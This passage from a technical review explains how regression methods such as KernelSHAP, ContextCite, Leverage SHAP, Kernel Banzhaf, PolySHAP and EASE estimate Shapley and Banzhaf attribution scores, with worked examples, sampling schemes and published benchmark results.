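| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Precision is the share of flagged players that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned players that the method flagged. "Fine-tuned" means that the team adapted the full model to each subset instead of training a new one. On both CIFAR-10 attacks and ImageNet, the method used fewer models than there were players. On the Amazon reviews it used more than twice as many models as players, so sparsity did not reduce the number of models below what an ordinary regression needs. The low recall in the second row shows the drawback of a strong penalty. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty that favours few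 nonzero scores, which avoids false alarms but can miss real contributors.

They also found a case where selecting and refitting went wrong. On a small version of the MNIST digits with poisoned examples, KernelSHAP with a lasso filter was as accurate as their method when samples were few. With more samples its error grew, apparently because the filter discarded one of the poisoned examples, which the second fit could not recover. Their method keeps the lasso coefficients as its final scores and did not have this problem, although its error was slightly higher than that of unfiltered KernelSHAP with more than 50 evaluations per example.

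#### Sentences in a language model's context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the lasso to language models. The players are usually the sentences of a text supplied with a question, and u(S) is the log-odds that the model generates its original response when the text contains only the sentences in S. It samples subsets uniformly at random and fits a lasso with an intercept. Without the penalty, the coefficients would therefore approach Banzhaf values as the number of samples grows.

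Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a mild penalty, with the strength set to 0.01 in scikit-learn, a software library whose lasso objective uses half the average squared error. For 0/1 columns and many samples, this moves each Banzhaf value 0.04 towards zero, which changes the odds of the response by about 4%. This shrinkage is small compared with the benefit of needing fewer evaluations. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 evaluations were enough to fit a linear model that predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences well.

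The lasso works here because few sentences affect a given generated statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two, and they usually found only a handful. Like any removal score, this count could miss sentences that duplicate one another. On news summaries and encyclopaedia questions, the lasso predicted results for unseen subsets better than ordinary least squares when evaluations were scarce.

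ContextCite evaluated its scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using two language models. With 32 evaluations, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. Leave-one-out needs one evaluation per sentence, and the average context ranged from 32 sentences for news articles to 166 for one of the question-answering datasets. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose removal lowers the response's likelihood most, but the effect of removing the top three or five together also depends on their interactions.

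ContextCite also did well at ranking the effects of random removals. The test's design partly favours it, because Banzhaf values are the coefficients that minimise the average squared error over random subsets.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same lasso and penalty strength to score individual tokens, and again relies on sparsity to fit the additive model with fewer evaluations than there are tokens.

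*AttriBoT* (2024) compares several ways of approximating leave-one-out scores and includes ContextCite among them. When each sentence is equally likely to be kept or dropped, ContextCite approximates these scores only if the sentences do not interact or their interactions cancel. Keeping each sentence with a probability close to 1 would bring the unpenalised coefficients closer to the leave-one-out scores. But at p = 0.99, the same lasso would shrink every score towards zero by about 1 instead of 0.04, and would give a zero score to any sentence whose removal changes the odds by less than a factor of about 2.7.

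## Fitting from a sample of coalitions

A game with 20 players has 1,048,576 coalitions, and each value of u takes at least one run of the model. In practice, software fits the additive model to a few hundred or a few thousand coalitions. Sampling adds random error to the coefficients, and the size of that error depends on how the software draws the coalitions and combines their values.

### Weights and sampling probabilities

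The software can apply the kernel by drawing coalitions uniformly and multiplying each squared error by π(S), or by drawing coalitions with probabilities proportional to π(S) and weighting all errors equally. GLIME's sampling remedy replaced the first approach with the second. In general, if S is drawn with probability q(S), its squared error should be multiplied by π(S)/q(S). The product of the probability and this factor is π(S), so as the sample grows, the coefficients approach the same values for every q that is positive wherever π is.

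At realistic sample sizes, the choice of q matters a great deal. For the Shapley kernel with thirty players, three common choices are:

| How the software draws coalitions | Factor on each squared error | Chance that a draw has size 1 or 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Every coalition equally likely | the kernel itself | 1 in 18 million |
| Every size from 1 to 29 equally likely | proportional to 1/[s(30 − s)] | 7% |
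| In proportion to the kernel | 1 | 26% |

Coalitions of sizes 1 and 29 carry 26% of the kernel's finite weight, yet 10,000 uniform draws would almost certainly include none of them.

If coalitions are sampled in proportion to the kernel and then weighted by it again, the fit uses π² and gives wrong coefficients however large the sample is. In the four-player game where the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank players 1 and 2 differently, the Shapley kernel weights coalitions of sizes 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2, and its square weights them 4 : 1 : 4. Using the square raises player 1's lead over player 2 from 1/3 to 0.8, although the scores still add up to the right total.

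The distortion grows with the number of players. With thirty players, coalitions of sizes 1 and 29 should have 2/29 (about 7%) of the influence on the comparison between two players, but squaring the kernel gives them 96%. The other 27 sizes then barely affect the fit, and the difference between two players' fitted values is close to the average of their inclusion and removal differences.

### KernelSHAP step by step

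KernelSHAP, in the form that Covert and Lee analyse, puts the kernel entirely into the sampling:

1. Evaluate u(∅) and u(D).
2. Draw a size s from 1 to d − 1 with probability proportional to 1/[s(d − s)]. With 20 players, size 1 has a probability of 14.8% and size 10 has 2.8%.
3. Draw one coalition of that size, with all of them equally likely, and evaluate u. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
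4. Compute a d × d matrix M, where M_ij is the share of draws that contain both i and j. Also compute a list g, where g_i is the sum of u(S) − u(∅) over the draws that contain i, divided by the total number of draws.
5. Solve two sets of linear equations, My = g and Mw = 1, where 1 stands for a list of d ones. The scores are b_i = y_i − c × w_i, and the number c makes them add up to u(D) − u(∅).

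Suppose three draws from the bicycle game are the wheels alone, the wheels with the frame, and the frame with the saddle. Their values are 4, 12 and 2. The equations give y = (4, 8, −6) and w = (3, −3, 6), so c is −3 and the scores are 13 for the wheels, −1 for the frame and 12 for the saddle. The Shapley values are 11, 9 and 4. The estimates add up to 24, as they would for any sample, so a correct total doesn't show that they are accurate.

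The method fails if two players, such as the frame and saddle, always appear together or not at all in the sampled coalitions, because M then has no inverse and the equations have no unique solution.

### Bias, variance and pairing

Merrick and Taly questioned whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the Shapley values over many runs. This is hard to determine because the solution multiplies the inverse of M by g, and both come from the same random draws. Covert and Lee proved that the estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows, but could not determine mathematically whether KernelSHAP is biased.

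They therefore built a provably unbiased version, which uses the exact expected value of M and estimates only g. The sampling probabilities determine this expected value. Its diagonal entries are ½, and the others follow from the probabilities of the coalition sizes. They also proposed drawing coalitions in pairs, each coalition S with its complement D∖S.

To compare the versions, they explained 100 predictions from each of four datasets and estimated how many samples each version needs to reach the same mean squared error. The table shows these sample counts relative to the fastest version.

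| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Usual | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Usual, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the usual one. The usual version's bias was negligible. On the census data with 256 samples, its average squared bias rounded to 0.0000 and its variance was 0.0007, compared with 0.0208 for the unbiased version. Pairing reduced the number of samples the usual version needed by a factor of about nine on average. Covert and Lee's pseudocode counts a pair as one sample, so if their table does too, pairing reduced the number of model evaluations by a factor of about 4.5.

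The usual version does better on these datasets because its regression corrects for which coalitions happen to be in the sample. If a game is additive, the usual version returns the exact coefficients from any sample that determines them, while the unbiased version still has random error. The usual version doesn't do better in every case, however. The table gives the large-sample variance for the bicycle game, summed over the three scores and multiplied by the number of evaluations.

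| Version | Bicycle game | Bicycle game with 10 added to every value of u |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 158 | 1,238 |
| Usual | 420 | 420 |
| Unbiased, paired | 100 | 100 |
| Usual, paired | 48 | 48 |

Without pairing, the usual version is worse here. The Shapley fit overestimates every coalition between the two end points, mostly by more than the value of u itself, and pairing cancels much of this shared error. The last column shows that adding a constant to u, which does not change the Shapley values, makes the unbiased version noisier unless the draws come in pairs. A large constant may explain the figure of 17,437 for German credit, where pairing helped the unbiased version most.

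Covert and Lee also write that pairing lowers the variance of every score in any game, but they prove this only for the entries of g, and each score combines several entries. If u(D∖S) is always the negative of u(S), the second evaluation in a pair adds no information, so pairing doubles the variance for a given number of evaluations.

If u is an average over random replacements or over a whole dataset, computing it precisely for each coalition is wasteful. Covert and Lee instead draw one random replacement or data row with each coalition and use the resulting noisy value in the regression. The estimates still approach the right scores, and this was much faster than computing each average first for SAGE and Shapley Effects, two methods that explain a model's behaviour across a dataset.

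### Deciding when to stop

KernelSHAP originally had no way to tell how many samples are enough. Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error is less than a fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest score. With t = 0.01 in the bicycle game, where the gap is 11 − 4 = 7, every standard error has to fall below 0.07.

For the unbiased version, the standard errors follow from a formula. For the usual version, the software also computes separate estimates from small batches of m draws and multiplies their variance by m/n to get the variance after n draws. This assumes that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, which Covert and Lee observed on three datasets but did not prove. The same assumption allows a forecast of the total number of draws, and halving t quadruples that number. In their tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as the runs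 went on.

With this test, the software may never stop if all players have the same Shapley value, because the true gap is then zero. The test is also a poor guide for tiny games. With pairing, the bicycle game needs about 3,300 random evaluations to pass, although evaluating each of its eight coalitions once gives the exact answer.

### Leverage scores

Sampling coalitions in proportion to the kernel is convenient, but other sampling probabilities can give smaller errors. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP (2024) samples them in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly a regression depends on each data point. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) restates the method and its guarantee.

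In the Shapley regression, a coalition with s players has leverage score 1/C(d, s). This is the kernel weight times s(d − s)/d, divided by the constant A from the closed formula for size-only kernels. The factor s(d − s)/d measures how far the coalition's on/off list is from a list with equal entries. It is small for very small and very large coalitions, so it partly offsets the higher weight the kernel gives them. Since there are C(d, s) coalitions of size s, every size has the same total leverage.

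The method therefore draws every size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, picks a random coalition of that size, and multiplies its squared error by a factor proportional to 1/[s(d − s)]. With 20 players, each size has a probability of 5.3%, so a sample of 2,000 coalitions would include about 105 draws of size 1, although only 20 such coalitions exist. In such cases, Fumagalli and colleagues evaluate all the coalitions of that size and use the remaining draws for other sizes.

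The guarantee is that, with on the order of d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) evaluations, the fitted model's weighted squared error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, with probability 1 − δ. In the bicycle game, if the error is within 1% of the smallest possible, the squared distance between the fitted scores and the Shapley values is at most 2.1, while the squared Shapley values add up to 218. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the number of evaluations needed grows with d but not how many to use.

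### Kernel Banzhaf

For Banzhaf values, all coalitions have the same leverage, so uniform sampling is already leverage sampling. In Kernel Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues draw coalitions uniformly, add each one's complement, and fit their centred regression, which has no intercept, to this sample. The pairing makes an intercept unnecessary. The predictions for a coalition and its complement are opposites, so the fitted coefficients depend only on the difference between the two values of u, and any constant in u cancels.

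The Kernel Banzhaf experiments used decision-tree models, for which a specialised algorithm can compute the exact Banzhaf values. They compared Kernel Banzhaf with two kinds of direct averaging. Monte Carlo sampling averages randomly chosen marginal contributions for each player separately. Maximum Sample Reuse, from Wang and Jia, takes the mean of u over the sampled coalitions that contain a player and subtracts the mean over those that don't. The table gives each method's error, which is the squared distance from the exact values divided by the sum of the squared exact values, as a median over 50 runs with 20 evaluations per player.

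| Dataset | Players | Evaluations | Monte Carlo | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 280 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 20 | 400 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 1,580 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | below 0.0001 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 2,020 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 4,820 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

On German credit, Kernel Banzhaf reached an error of 0.0009 using 400 of more than a million coalitions. That error corresponds to a distance of about 3% of the length of the score vector. Kernel Banzhaf also had the lowest error on the other three datasets, and tests on small neural networks gave similar results.

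The table shows where the improvement comes from, using the wheels' Banzhaf value in the bicycle game as an example. It gives the variance of each estimate in large samples, multiplied by the total number of evaluations for all three parts.

| Estimate of the wheels' Banzhaf value | Variance × evaluations |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo over marginal contributions | 324 |
| Weighted average of u | 280 |
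| Difference between two means | 136 |
| Regression with an intercept | 63 |
| Kernel Banzhaf with pairs | 18 |

The difference between two means still contains all the variation that the frame and saddle cause. Regression removes the additive part of that variation, and pairing removes some of the rest. Monte Carlo comes last here because the wheels' marginal contributions range from 4 to 22. In the experiments, Monte Carlo beat sample reuse, which would be expected if marginal contributions varied little between coalitions.

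Liu and colleagues also added random noise to every value of u. Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest error when the noise was low. At higher noise levels, sample reuse and the version without pairs did as well, because an additive model cannot explain pure noise. Monte Carlo had the highest error at every noise level, probably because each marginal contribution is the difference between two noisy values.

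The guarantee has the same form as for Leverage SHAP. It limits the error in the table above to εγ, where γ is the part of u that the additive model leaves unexplained divided by the part it explains. The model has no intercept, so the mean of u counts as unexplained, which raises γ from 0.36 to 1.20 in the bicycle game. Liu and colleagues report a median γ of about 100 on their smaller datasets and call this small. With γ = 100, guaranteeing an error of 0.001 requires ε = 0.00001 and on the order of 100,000 evaluations per player. Liu and colleagues achieved errors of that size with 20 evaluations per player, so the guarantee does not explain how well the method works.

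They extend the regression to other semivalues but advise caution. The extended bound contains a factor that equals 1 for Banzhaf values and can be much larger for other semivalues. By their formula, it is almost 5,000 for the Shapley value with 20 players. They write that their initial experiments suggest a real loss of accuracy, but they leave the question open.

### SIM-Shapley

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, replace one large regression with a series of small ones. Each step draws a new batch of coalitions from the Shapley kernel and updates the scores to

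new scores = t × old scores + (1 − t) × δ

where t is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The list δ minimises the batch's squared error under the usual sum constraint, plus a ridge penalty on δ itself. A variant called Stable-SIM-Shapley rejects batches that make the scores vary too much, and corrects for the arbitrary starting point.

Fan and colleagues compared running times with KernelSHAP on four datasets, repeating each experiment 100 times:

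| Dataset and model | KernelSHAP | SIM-Shapley | Stable version | Correlation of the stable version with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, XGBoost | 12.6 s | 8.5 s | 8.6 s | 0.959 |
| German credit, CatBoost | 3.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.983 |
| Bank marketing, CatBoost | 7.5 s | 1.7 s | 2.3 s | 0.982 |
| Airbnb, neural network | 3.2 s | 1.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.912 |

The time savings range from about a third to 85%, but these results do not show that the scores are equally accurate. With large batches, the updates converge to the solution of a ridge-penalised Shapley fit, which pulls all the scores towards their mean. Correlation does not measure this shrinkage, because it stays at 1 when every score moves the same fraction of the way to the mean. Without the penalty, the best δ would cancel the old scores, so the result would depend only on the latest batch.

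SIM-Shapley's stopping rule is also too lenient. It divides the variance of the successive estimates by the number of steps, which would be right for an average of independent estimates. But the algorithm returns the latest estimate, so the rule underestimates its uncertainty, and part of the time saved may come from stopping too soon. The convergence proof assumes uniformly drawn coalitions, although the algorithm draws them from the Shapley kernel. On hospital records, the ten most important features according to SIM-Shapley included only three of SAGE's top ten.

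### PolySHAP

Fumagalli and colleagues keep the single large regression but add interaction terms. The term for a group T equals 1 when all members of T are present and 0 otherwise. The fit uses the Shapley kernel, corrected for the sampling probabilities, and all the coefficients must add up to u(D) − u(∅). A player's Shapley value is then its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of each group it belongs to.

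When the model has a term for each pair of parts, the exact fit to the bicycle game gives coefficients of 2 for the wheels, 0 for the frame and −2 for the saddle. The pair coefficients are 12 for the wheels and frame, 6 for the wheels and saddle, and 6 for the frame and saddle. Splitting each pair coefficient equally between its two parts gives the wheels 2 + 12/2 + 6/2 = 11, the frame 0 + 12/2 + 6/2 = 9 and the saddle −2 + 6/2 + 6/2 = 4. These are the Shapley values, even though the model has no term for all three parts together and most of its coefficients differ from the true interaction dividends.

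The conversion works for any choice of interaction terms. The larger model's normal equations include those for the individual players, so an additive Shapley fit to its residuals would give every player a Shapley value of zero. The conversion computes the Shapley values of the fitted part exactly.

Fitting a model with interaction terms takes more evaluations because there are more coefficients to estimate. With 20 players, the additive model has 20 coefficients. Adding all pairs brings the total to 210, and adding all triples brings it to 1,350. For larger games, Fumagalli and colleagues include only some of the terms.

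#### Why pairing works

Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions returns the same scores as PolySHAP with all pair terms fitted to the same sample, so the additive model captures pair interactions even though it has no terms for them.

The reason is that the two errors from a coalition S and its complement are smallest together when the scores of the players in S add up to

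½ × [u(S) − u(∅)] + ½ × [u(D) − u(D∖S)]

This is the average of what S adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to all the other players. Suppose the game has no interactions among three or more players. The dividend of a pair inside S then counts in full in both brackets. The dividend of a pair with one member in S counts only in the second bracket, so half of it enters the average. The Shapley value also gives each member half of a pair's dividend, so the average equals the sum of the Shapley values of the players in S. KernelSHAP can therefore compute the Shapley values of such a game exactly from d − 1 suitable pairs of complementary coalitions plus the empty and full coalitions, which takes 40 evaluations for 20 players.

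For any other game, u is the sum of the fitted model with pair terms and a remainder. Paired KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values of the fitted model and, by the normal equations, zeros for the remainder. This explains the large savings that Covert and Lee measured. It also means that adding pair terms to a paired sample requires more evaluations without improving the estimates.

#### Results on fifteen games

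Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, each for 30 different inputs, using between d + 1 and 20,000 evaluations. The models being explained included random forests, image classifiers and a sentiment classifier for film reviews. Without pairing, each added order of interactions lowered the error once the sample was large enough to fit the extra terms, whereas with pairing the error began to fall only when triples were added. The model with all triples was the most accurate method on five tabular games with 8 to 30 players: Housing, Adult, Estate, Forest and Cancer.

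The gains were smaller in games with 60 or more players. Sixty players form 34,220 triples, more than the largest budget, so the model could include only a fraction of them. Pairing also made the results with triples the same as those with all groups of four. Fumagalli and colleagues conjecture that, with pairing, every odd order gives the same results as the next even one.

RegressionMSR was the only other comparable method. It fits boosted decision trees to the sampled values of u, computes the trees' Shapley values, and corrects them by averaging the remaining errors. The comparison favours RegressionMSR because the models behind the tabular games were also tree-based. It performed poorly on one synthetic game with 60 players.

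### When regression beats direct averaging

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, bring most of these methods under one formula. Every semivalue is a weighted sum of the values u(S), and ρ(S) stands for the weight of u(S) in that sum. In large samples, each method behaves as if it computed the score for a simpler game h exactly and estimated the rest by averaging:

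score of h + average of [ρ(S)/q(S)] × [u(S) − h(S)]

The methods differ in h and in the sampling probabilities q:

- For a plain weighted average, h is zero. The unbiased version of KernelSHAP is of this kind.
- Sample reuse implicitly sets h to the mean of u over the coalitions with the player, or over those without.
- For KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and PolySHAP, h is the model that the regression would fit to all coalitions.
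- RegressionMSR chooses h explicitly, and any model with easily computed scores will do.

The leading part of the mean squared error is the variance of the averaged term divided by the number of evaluations. Regression is therefore more accurate than averaging when the fitted model's errors, multiplied by ρ(S)/q(S), vary less than the values of u multiplied by the same ratio. This holds for most of the games in these experiments, because additive models describe them fairly well. It fails for the bicycle game under the Shapley constraints, where the variance is 420 with regression and 158 without.

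For Banzhaf values from uniform draws, the multiplier is the same size for every coalition. Ordinary least squares with an intercept minimizes the average squared error, so in large samples it never does worse than a weighted average or a difference between means. The variance of its estimates is proportional to the share of the variation in u that the additive model leaves unexplained, which is 27% for the bicycle game.

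The formula is useful only if the sample is large enough for the leading part to dominate. Liu, Lee and colleagues prove that on the order of d log⁴ d evaluations are enough for KernelSHAP, and d log² d for Leverage SHAP. With fewer evaluations, estimating a complicated h can add more error than it removes, so a simple average or a small model may do better.

#### Choosing both the model and the sample

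Their own method, EASE, uses 20% of its evaluations as a pilot sample to estimate which coalition sizes have the largest weighted errors, then draws more coalitions of those sizes. It also chooses h to make the weighted errors vary as little as possible, whereas RegressionMSR fits the values of u without these weights. To avoid fitting h and averaging its errors on the same data, EASE fits h on one half of the sample and averages the errors on the other, then swaps the halves.

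Liu, Lee and colleagues first tested EASE on artificial games with 40 players and many large interactions. With the same type of model for h, it had lower errors at every budget than RegressionMSR, PolySHAP with pair terms, and a weighted-average method called OFA. Its advantage over RegressionMSR shrank as they shifted more of the games' variation to individual players and pairs, since this left smaller errors for the adapted sampling to reduce. For weighted Banzhaf values, methods designed for a particular score were sometimes better.

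They then estimated Shapley values in six real games with up to 200 evaluations per player. In two of them, the players were the 50 US states, and u(S) measured how well a model trained on census records from the states in S predicted incomes in Pennsylvania. The other four were used to explain predictions, one for CIFAR-10 images with 16 patches and three for medical and social datasets with 30 to 101 features. EASE with a simple, nearly additive h had the lowest error over most of the budget range. It led most clearly in the census and image games, and RegressionMSR was close behind in the other three. The reference scores in the census games were estimates from 200,000 evaluations, because 50 players have about 10^15 coalitions, too many to evaluate.
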